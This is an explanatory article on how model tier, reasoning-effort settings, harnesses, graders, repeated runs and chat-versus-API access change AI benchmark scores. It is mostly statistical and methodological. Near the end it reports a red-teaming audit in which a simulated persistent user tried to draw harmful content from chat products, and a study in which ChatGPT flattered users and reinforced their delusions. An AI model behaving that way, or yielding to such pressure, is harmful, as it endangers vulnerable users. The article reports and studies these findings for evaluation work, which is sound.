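# How model tier, reasoning settings, repeated runs and test automation change the measured results of AI models

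## What an AI evaluation score describes

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks, marks its answers and averages the marks into a score. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that many evaluators use. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone do harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems. Most of the models are large language models, which take in and produce text, including computer code and commands to other programs.

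An AI evaluation score describes a model in a particular configuration, meaning everything that the evaluator set or left at its default during the test: the model's version and tier, its reasoning setting, the interface, the tools, the limits on time and length, and the test program. The same model can get a different score with another setting, another test program or more attempts, yet people usually quote a score as if it belonged to the model alone, as in "Model A gets 72%." *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of the software that surrounds language models, concludes that nobody can interpret a benchmark score without the configuration that produced it.

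### From prompt to score

Suppose one task in a test is to repair a small program that rejects some valid dates. The task consists of written instructions, the faulty program and a set of checks that the repaired program must pass.

An evaluator first chooses a model, and a brand name is rarely enough to identify one. As of December 2026, OpenAI recommends that developers use GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, GPT-6.1 Terra for lower cost and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost and delay. These are examples of model tiers, which are models or service levels sold under a common name. The free and paid plans of a chat product are also tiers, and they can give users different models. When OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, for example, it did not make the model available to free users. The model a name refers to can also change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for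 "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family, and in May 2026 the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which OpenAI lists beside the undated gpt-4o.

Among the settings, reasoning effort has the most influence on many current models. It controls how much a model reasons, and in some products how much it acts, before it answers. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by Raschka, distinguishes it from the choice of tier, which changes the model itself. Changing the effort level makes the same model use more or fewer words to work out its answer. A smaller model at high effort sometimes matches the score of a larger one at low effort. Two tests that leave effort at its default may still use different levels, because defaults vary between models. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for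 developers who use Claude, lists the default as "high" for Claude Opus 5 and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5.

A program called the harness then sends tasks to the model, runs the model's tools, collects its answers and passes them to the grader. In most tests the harness starts a new session for each task, meaning a conversation with no earlier messages. The model may receive more than the task itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any files in use, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. Instructions can vary even for a plain multiple-choice test. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four possible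 answers each. Each program worded its instructions differently.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens (the four GPQA programs had defaults of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0). One different draw early on can lead to a different repair. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, but outputs still vary, partly because of how a provider's computers group requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. When Epoch AI reached one open model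 through an intermediary, the effort setting was not passed correctly to one provider, and "low", "medium" and "high" all performed the same.

For the date program, the model will probably need tools. It requests a file, the harness opens the file and returns the text, the model proposes a change, and the harness applies it. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. The harness determines which tools exist, how much of the earlier work stays in view, what happens after an error and when to stop. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to results cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Six leading models, all on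 the standard harness, scored between 41.0% and 45.9%.

When the model stops, a grader marks the result. Here the grader is a program that runs the checks. For a question with a fixed answer, the grader compares the model's answer with the key. For an essay, the grader may be a second language model with a marking scheme. A grader can mark a good answer wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though the loophole gave the customer a better result. The same article reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, had checks that required a file to be in a location the instructions didn't mention.

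Finally, the harness averages the marks. A run means going through all the tasks once in one configuration, and a run in which the model passes 72 of 100 tasks gives a score of 72%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that one can read such a score as the share of tasks completed or as the probability of completing a single task. These readings differ because each task has its own success rate. A model that always solves the same 72 tasks and no others scores 72% in every run, while a model with a 72% chance on each task has the same average but its score varies from run to run.

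### Three questions a score may answer

An evaluator may want to know what a model can do at its best, what an ordinary user gets from it, or which of two models is better. No single configuration suits all three purposes.

Measuring a model at its best depends on elicitation, the choices an evaluator makes to bring out what the model can do, such as prompts, tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques including prompting the model to split up a task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The evaluator also raises the reasoning effort and token limits until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound.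 AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that going beyond commonly published limits helped a good deal on hard mathematics and hacking, but much less on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions.

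If an evaluator tunes by trying twenty prompts and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises tuning on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and reporting the score on tasks not used for tuning.

A test of what an ordinary user gets should match that user's situation: the tier on their plan, the default effort, the product's own interface and instructions, its safeguards switched on, and as many attempts as the user would really make. The number of attempts can change the result considerably. If a model passes a task three times in four, it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding all three times. The higher figure is useful to a programmer who can test each answer and discard the failures,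 and the lower one to a business whose customers receive the model's answers unchecked.

Comparing two models fairly requires treating them equally, but people disagree about what that means. The tasks, grader and marking rules have to be the same, or a difference in scores may come from the marking. Prompts and settings are harder to make equal, as the International Network's guide acknowledges, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that tailoring the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult. However, a standard harness may happen to fit one model better. Using the same effort label for both models does not guarantee equal effort either. Anthropic says that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce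 the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5.

If a model scores 80% at its highest effort setting, counting the best of five attempts, that score is poor evidence of what a free user will get. It is also poor evidence that the model is better than a rival that scored 74% at default effort in one attempt.

### Standard error and the 95% interval

Differences between scores are measured in percentage points. A rise from 72% to 76% is 4 points, or a relative increase of 5.6%. Whether a 4-point difference is meaningful depends on how much a score can vary by chance.

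The standard error measures this. It is the typical distance between a score and the success rate that the score estimates. Let *p* be a model's chance of passing a task drawn at random from a large stock of similar tasks. Each mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

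standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The true *p* is unknown, so the evaluator uses the score in its place to estimate the standard error. For 72 passes on 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 8.8 points, on each side of the score, from about 63% to 81%. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with new tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate on such tasks.

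The standard error of a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so using 400 tasks instead of 100 would only halve it, to 2.2 points. An evaluator who tunes prompts on 75 of the 100 tasks and reports a score on the other 25 doubles the standard error, to 9 points.

Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a single run at 77% has a standard error of 3 points and a 95% interval from 71% to 83%, which includes all of those averages.

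The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the tasks the evaluator cares about. It accounts for random variation in which tasks are in the test and in the model's outputs. A wrong tier, a broken tool or a faulty grader can shift a score by any amount without widening the interval.

### Reproducing a number, a ranking or a conclusion

Saying that a second team reproduced a test result can mean that it got the same value, the same finding or the same conclusion. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes this distinction from Cohen and colleagues. In a model comparison, the value is the score and the finding is usually a ranking.

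Repeating an evaluation seldom gives exactly the same score. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites a survey of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from language research, in which 14% matched exactly. Those systems were older and simpler than today's models. The 100-task test has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a repeat score of 69% instead of 72% would be no cause for concern.

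A ranking of models can hold when their scores change, provided the scores change together, but often they don't. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of similar strength, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on 100 programming tasks, running each model twice with each of three harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under the same harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the order changed in six of nine cases. Three of those six reversals involve a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200, so the evidence is less firm than the count suggests. The 13-point swing, for GLM-5.1, is much harder to attribute to chance.

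A conclusion can be wrong even when the scores and ranking behind it are reproducible. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a team that rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition in understanding arguments. One score was identical, the other five were within 0.036 of the originals, and the ranking was the same. The scores fell sharply when the team ran the systems on a corrected version of the competition's data, without the accidental clues to the right answers. The original scores were therefore poor evidence that the systems understood arguments.

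## Choosing and recording the model tier and reasoning setting

A provider may pass some of an evaluator's requests to a different model from the one requested, or apply a different reasoning effort level.

### Choosing a tier

The right tier to test depends on the question. To find out whether any model on the market could help someone break into a computer system, an evaluator should test the most capable tiers. A company with a million documents to process may only be able to afford the smaller tiers, so a result for the largest would be little use to it.

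To get the best result at a given price, an evaluator has to consider tier and effort together, because a large model at modest effort can cost less than a smaller one at maximum effort. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's code changes. The newsletter criticalinsights reports that on the benchmark's hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 at medium effort scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at any effort, for about the same cost or less.

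Some tiers are modes of a single model. OpenAI used to sell "pro" versions under their own names, such as GPT-5.5 Pro. From GPT-5.6 on, pro is a mode that evaluators can switch on to make the ordinary model do more work on each request. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for its test software, Inspect, lists this mode separately from effort, so "GPT-5.6 at high effort" can mean the model with pro mode on or off.

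Safeguards can also change which model answers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, but its safety classifiers, programs that screen requests for possible misuse, flagged 42% of its calls. Those calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% when tested by itself. The flags affected 26% of Fable 5's attempts, so its score describes a mixture of two models. A customer with the same safeguards and the same fallback would get that mixture too, which makes 33.7% a fair estimate for such a customer and probably too low an estimate of what Fable 5 can do. (Software faults can also put a session on the wrong tier without any notice.)

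### How effort settings work

The effort setting often reaches the model as ordinary text. For example, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to respond to a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" at the start of the prompt.

Raschka describes two ways to train this response. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The developer puts an effort label in each prompt and subtracts a charge for every token the model writes, with a higher charge when the label asks for low effort. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model in this way, on an effort scale from 0 to 1. The company has not published its formula, but it was probably something like this:

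reward = correctness − λ(*e*) × number of tokens

Here *e* is the effort level and λ(*e*) is the penalty per token, which falls as *e* rises. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Another 2,000 tokens of reasoning then lower the score by 0.2, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. At a tenth of that penalty, the threshold is 2 points.

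In supervised fine-tuning, the developer instead trains the model to imitate example answers of the desired length for each label. NVIDIA first trained the medium-effort mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra on examples that a gpt-oss model had written at medium effort, then refined it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the different modes of V4 and combined them into one. V4's highest mode also adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible, but Raschka notes that this instruction would not have the same effect on a model without this training.

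An effort label therefore influences how much a model reasons, but the number of tokens still varies from task to task. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance" on whether Claude should think about a request and how deeply. A token budget is stricter. When Nemotron's reasoning reaches its budget, the program running the model ends the reasoning and has the model write its answer. For several older Claude models, Inspect converts effort labels into token budgets, setting "low" to 4,096 tokens and "high" to 16,000.

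On some models the setting mainly limits reasoning. GPT-5.6 treats it as an upper limit and may do no reasoning on an easy prompt, even at a high setting. Anthropic said when it introduced Claude's setting with Opus 4.5 that it also affects the model's explanations and tool use. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more of its work at higher effort before it returns to the user. At lower effort it is more likely to ask the user for information than to use tokens finding it. An automated test usually has no user to ask, so an attempt at low effort may fail because nobody replies.

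FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, ran into this difference when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. At low effort, the model seemed to ignore instructions about when and how to search the web, but at medium effort it followed them. FutureSearch had expected low effort to resemble Gemini 3 Pro's low thinking level, which does the usual research with less reasoning. It doesn't report how often it saw the problem, but the observation fits Anthropic's description of the setting. With one Grok model, effort controls how many copies of the model work together.

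### What an unset parameter means

UK AISI lists the effort that each model uses when a request contains no value. The Claude models compare as follows.

| Model | Effort if unset | Can the evaluator turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | The model chooses | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
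| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | No, but it can limit reasoning to short notes between tool calls |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | High | No |

Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and changing nothing else also lowers the default effort from high to medium. If the score stays the same, the lower effort may have hidden an improvement in the model. Asking for no reasoning does not help, because the request has no effect and Opus 5.5 still reasons at its default effort.

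Defaults differ more widely between developers. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon default to medium, Grok 4.7 to high and Kimi K3.1 Pro to max, while Mistral Medium 3.5 does no reasoning unless the request enables it. A table of scores "at default settings" could therefore include one model at maximum reasoning and another with none. Product defaults can also change after release, as Claude Code's did in March 2026.

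Setting the effort explicitly avoids most of these problems, but the value that takes effect may still differ from the one requested. Inspect accepts seven levels, from "none" to "max", and translates them into whatever each provider supports. On Gemini 4 Argon, "high", "xhigh" (extra high) and "max" all become high. On Mistral's reasoning models, the six levels other than "none" all become high. DeepSeek's servers currently run V4 Pro at high effort when the request specifies low. Effort can also interfere with other settings. GPT-5.5 and later models reject a temperature value when they reason at their default effort, and Inspect then drops the temperature and logs a warning.

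A language model used as a grader also has an effort setting. In *The Non-Obvious Impact of Reasoning Defaults*, Anand describes using GPT-5 Nano to mark a student assignment against a six-point checklist. At minimal effort, the grader reported that parts of a perfect answer were missing and sometimes passed an answer that lacked a required section. At medium effort, the model's default, it marked correctly but used about 3,000 more tokens. This is one teacher's experience with one assignment, but the errors were clear, and they would have looked like changes in the quality of the students' work.

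Effort labels aren't comparable between generations of a model either. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model at minimum effort matched the best performance of Opus 4.7, reached at maximum effort, on SWE-bench Pro. This is a tie with one predecessor on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 at low effort beats earlier models in general. In its announcement of Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that the two models use about the same number of tokens on coding tasks at their default settings, and that the setting called "extra" elsewhere is "xhigh" in Claude Code.

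### Does more effort raise the score?

More effort usually helps on hard tasks, up to a point. On FrontierBench, Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 25% with low effort, 39% with high, 44.4% with xhigh and 43% with max, averaging five attempts at each of the 74 tasks. Anthropic treats the drop from xhigh to max as noise, and a rough calculation supports this. If an evaluator runs the same *n* tasks *k* times, the standard error from run-to-run variation is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *nk*), where *p* is the average score. It equals this limit when the model has the same chance of passing every task, and is smaller when the chances differ. For 74 tasks and five attempts, the limit is 2.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or 3.6 points, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 7 points. The 1.4-point drop is well within that range,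 while the 19-point rise from low to xhigh is far outside it.

FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports declines in accuracy on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding datasets and verifying facts.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Change in points | Cost per task, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | −0.1 | $0.31 to $0.46 |
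| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | +1.9 | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | −2.0 | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 | $0.25 to $0.39 |

FutureSearch gives no confidence intervals and does not state how many times it ran each task. If it ran each of the 150 tasks once, chance could produce a difference of up to about 11 points between two settings, and with five runs of each task, up to about 5 points. The true noise may be smaller, but the published figures do not show that the declines are real. The same applies to the gain for Opus 4.6, which FutureSearch calls meaningful although it is slightly smaller than the decline for Gemini 3 Flash. FutureSearch also describes the GPT-5 result as a 3-point penalty, but its scores show a fall of 1.5 points, which is 3% of the original score.

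FutureSearch suggests that extra reasoning leads models to doubt good early findings and pursue marginal sources. That may happen, but the article doesn't measure how often. Its evidence on cost is much stronger. High effort cost about 50% to 180% more per task, and none of the four models gained more than 2 points.

The results for Opus 5 on FrontierCode are better evidence of a real decline at higher effort. Cognition runs each model five times at every available effort level and reports the average at the best one (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). In its results, which Anthropic reproduces in its system card, Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, with 53.4% on the 100 main tasks and 63.6% on the full set of 150. Its score declined at effort levels above high. With 100 tasks and five runs, chance could account for a difference of up to about 6 points between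 two levels, so only a larger drop would be hard to explain as noise. The full set includes the main tasks, so its result is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic found that at higher settings Opus 5 tended to make unrequested changes, such as reorganising nearby code, which FrontierCode's grader penalises. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within scope, the score recovered on most of the affected tasks. Some recovery was likely anyway, because tasks on which a model happened to do badly tend to go better on a second try, and Anthropic does not mention rerunning them without the instruction. Still, the unrequested changes are visible in the code, so it is credible that they lowered the score. Whether they should count against the model depends on the purpose of the test. A maintainer who wants a small repair gets a worse result at maximum effort, but the model can apparently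 produce one if the prompt asks for it.

The software company Latitude looked for a similar decline and found none. It published a prediction that Opus 5 would do best at middle effort levels, then ran 155 attempts at repairing bugs. When the model could run tests on its repairs, it solved 18 out of 18 at every effort level, and max effort cost 1.9 times as much as low. With the tests hidden, it succeeded in 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 out of 13 attempts as effort rose from low to max. The increase is too large to be chance, but all the hidden-test attempts involved one bug, so they are weak evidence about other bugs. Most of the failures came from rewriting a part of the program that should have stayed as it was, much as on FrontierCode, but here this became less common at higher effort. Latitude's prompt told the model to change as little as possible. Perhaps higher effort makes a model follow such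 an instruction more carefully, and makes it attempt more when there is no such instruction, but Latitude had not tested this.

(Latitude also quotes scores of 44.4% and 43.3% as the FrontierCode decline. They appear to be Opus 5's results on FrontierBench, the ones that Anthropic attributes to noise.)

A token limit that is too low can also reduce measured accuracy at high effort, because the model needs more tokens and may run out before it answers. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested this on two gpt-oss models with multiple-choice questions. They let each model finish at low or medium effort, then stopped its high-effort reasoning at the same length and took the answer it favoured at that point. The completed reasoning was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. High effort could reach a higher final accuracy when it was allowed to finish. An evaluator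 who sets the same tight limit for every effort level may conclude that reasoning does harm, when the limit caused the failures. Latitude nearly made this mistake when its first attempt at maximum effort hit the output limit. Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at xhigh or max.

Formatting can have a similar effect. In an earlier version of one research test, Anthropic asked Claude to put its report between two markers. At high effort, models occasionally left out the markers, and the grader scored their complete reports as empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file, which recovered the lost scores. Before concluding that higher effort lowered a score, an evaluator should read some of the failed attempts and count how many reached a limit or produced output the grader couldn't read.

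An easy benchmark can hide the benefit of a higher reasoning setting. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at both high and max effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max.

### Which effort setting to test

The product's default settings are suitable for testing what ordinary users get, but they are a weak basis for comparing the models themselves, because each developer balances quality, speed and cost differently.

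The highest setting is more suitable for measuring what a model can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that runs every model at maximum effort in the same harness, five times on each of 34 tasks, for up to 20 hours each time. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the main danger is under-elicitation, which means getting less out of a model than a determined user would. A low score might then falsely reassure people. Raising the limits until the score levels off guards against this, but Opus 5's results on FrontierCode suggest that the highest setting may not give the highest score, so the evaluator should also test at least one level below the maximum.

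Scores for the same model can come from different effort levels, so anyone who copies them into a table needs to copy the effort levels too. Anthropic's standard configuration for Opus 4.8 was maximum effort, averaged over five trials. However, it used high effort for the model's 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its 96.7% on a mathematical olympiad, where runs at higher settings sometimes exceeded the token limit. ARC Prize ran its newest test on Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time.

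Comparing models at equal cost avoids the problem of labels. In FutureSearch's results, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 cost almost the same at low effort, $0.24 and $0.25 per task, and Opus 4.6 led by 3.5 points. At high effort it led by 6.9 points, but it also cost $0.55 against GPT-5's $0.39, so part of the larger lead may reflect the extra spending. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the low-effort comparison is more useful. However, prices change, so an equal-cost comparison can go out of date even if the models stay the same. A buyer who needs quick answers might prefer to compare at equal time. At low effort the two models differed much more in time than in cost, with Opus 4.6 taking 159 seconds per task and GPT-5 taking 526.

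A sweep, which tests every setting and reports each score with its cost, can answer all of these questions. Readers can look up the result at the default setting, the maximum or the setting that fits their budget. Epoch AI presents CursorBench, a test of coding agents, this way, listing most models once per effort level with their cost, token use and number of steps. Sweeps are expensive, though. For a model with five effort levels, running FrontierCode's 150 tasks five times at each level takes 3,750 attempts.

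Reporting only the best result from a sweep introduces a small upward bias. If five settings are equally good, the highest of their five measured scores will on average be about 1.2 standard errors too high. On FrontierCode's 100 main tasks, that could raise the score by as much as 2.6 points. Most of this bias cancels out when the rival model has the same number of settings, but a model with only two settings gains less from the selection. The evaluator can remove the bias by running the winning setting again and reporting the new score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts each model at its best effort level and records that level and the harness in its downloadable data.

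An evaluator who can test only two reasoning settings should usually choose the default and the highest. A large gap between their scores means any single score for the model would be misleading, while a small gap suggests the reasoning setting matters little for these tasks.

### A settings record

A useful record separates what the evaluator requested from what the model did. The provider may not report the effort it applied, but the harness may log warnings about settings it changed or dropped. Many providers also report the number of reasoning tokens, so the evaluator can run a few tasks at two levels and compare the counts. If "low" and "high" use the same amount, the setting probably isn't reaching the model. A count of zero on a single easy task doesn't show whether the setting worked, because a model like GPT-5.6 may skip reasoning on easy tasks at any level.

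The record should also include the benchmark's version. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's main tasks when Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, and 46.5% on version 1.1, both at its best effort setting.

The following record is for an invented test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 programming tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model identifier requested | claude-opus-5-5, through Anthropic's own interface for developers |
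| Model identifier returned | claude-opus-5-5 on all 300 attempts |
| Tier | Opus, standard pay-per-use service |
| Fallback model | None; safeguards refused 2 attempts, which count as failures |
| Effort requested | High (the default is medium) |
| Effort confirmed | No warnings in the log; median of 7,400 reasoning tokens per task, against 3,100 at medium in a 10-task trial |
| Temperature | Not set |
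| Token limit | 64,000 per response; 1 attempt reached it |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per task; no attempt reached it |
| Tools | Read files, edit files, run commands; no internet access |
| Harness | Inspect, with the test code and software versions saved beside the results |
| Tasks | All 100, version 1.1 |
| Grader | A program that runs hidden checks; no language model |
| Attempts | 1 per task in each of 3 runs; score averaged over the runs |
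| Dates | 1 to 3 December 2026, one run per day |

If the evaluator cannot find out a setting, the entry should be "unknown", since a reader could take a blank to mean the default.

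## Testing a chat product or an API, and what a fresh session controls

An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a model and collect the replies. Most evaluators use one because it costs little and is easy to automate. But most people use chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app, in which the provider puts instructions, filters and other software around the model. A score measured through an API can therefore be wrong for the chat product, even if both use the same model name.

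### What a chat product adds

This table is adapted from a longer list in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

| | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The provider adds its own to each conversation | None, unless the developer writes some |
| Choice of model | The product may route a message to another model | The request names a model |
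| Memory | The product may use earlier chats, stored facts and the user's custom instructions | None, unless the developer supplies it |
| Web search and other tools | May start automatically | Off, unless the developer enables them |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | Mostly the provider's choice | The developer can set many of them |
| Filters | May block a message or change a reply | Usually fewer |
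| Plan | Affects which models the user gets and how many messages they can send | The developer usually pays by use |

Any one of these, such as web search, can change a result considerably. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six AI systems multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. The systems in one comparison scored 89–97% with search on and 51–61% with it off.

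Filters can affect results as much. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) had a language model play a persistent user who tried to get harmful content out of four chat products, in conversations of up to 20 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Meta AI's filter stopped 87% of the conversations with that product, and only 5% ended with the content supplied in full. But the filter mostly reacted to the harmless opening messages, so Meta AI's good result came partly from blocking questions that an ordinary user might ask.

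Routing is harder to notice. In the same audit, a free ChatGPT account got GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 7% of the time. Some conversations began on GPT-5.5 and switched to GPT-5.3-mini partway through. A free Gemini account got Gemini 3.5 Flash 60% of the time and the lighter 3.1 Flash-Lite 40% of the time.

Suppose the smaller of two models passes 60% of a test's tasks and the larger passes 90%. A product that uses the larger model for 7% of tasks will score about 62%, and one that uses it for 40% will score 72%. If the provider changes that share, the product's score can move by 10 points even though neither model has changed.

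Routing also makes it hard to explain a gap between a product and an API. Steel and colleagues tried to get harmful content from ChatGPT and succeeded in 62% of 60 conversations through the API and 38% of 60 in the app, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, their API tests used GPT-5.3-chat, which the free account in the app never received, so the app's lower figure could come from its safeguards, its models or both.

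### How far API scores carry over

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine ordinary benchmarks, five times each. They sent each question to the chat product and the API within seconds of each other. API scores were 3.4 points higher on average (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6), and all seven systems did worse in chat, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The chat products were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question received the same mark 94.8% of the time in chat and 96.9% of the time through the API.

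The difference varied much more on single benchmarks. On WinoGrande, in which the model picks the word that fills a blank in a sentence, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 3 points higher in ChatGPT than through the API. So an evaluator can't convert an API score into a chat score by subtracting 3.4 points.

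Rankings carried over from the API to chat when the systems' scores were far apart. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with scores from about 12% to 63%, the correlation between the API and chat rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects where every system scored about 92% to 96%, it was 0.11. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 in chat. The team counts this as a reversal, but 0.7 points is about one question out of 133, so it is safer to say that the lead disappeared.

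The team tried to make the API match the product by adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. Across 45 comparisons, the average absolute gap between product and API scores went from 6.5 points to 6.4. In one case, the instructions widened the gap considerably. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91% on HellaSwag in ChatGPT and 88% through the plain API, but only 63% through the API with the copied instructions. Changing the temperature had no clear effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning setting had a clear effect in only one of eight comparisons.

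The cause of the gap isn't clear from these results. The circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the providers don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in chat. Whatever the cause, an API score was an unreliable guide to how the chat product performed.

### Safety behaviour in chat and through an API

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University studied how ChatGPT responds, over longer conversations, to a user who is drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user without a fixed script, starting from one of 14 opening messages: five suggested mania or psychosis, five suggested a conspiracy theory, and four were more open-ended, such as asking whether the chatbot is conscious. For each opening, the team ran one 20-turn conversation in chat and one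 through the API with each of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages across by hand for the chat conversations.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every reply. They looked for four negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four positive ones (disagreeing, calming the user, moving to a safer subject and suggesting outside help), and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the total strength per turn, averaged over the 14 conversations and the two human graders, with standard errors in brackets.

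| | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

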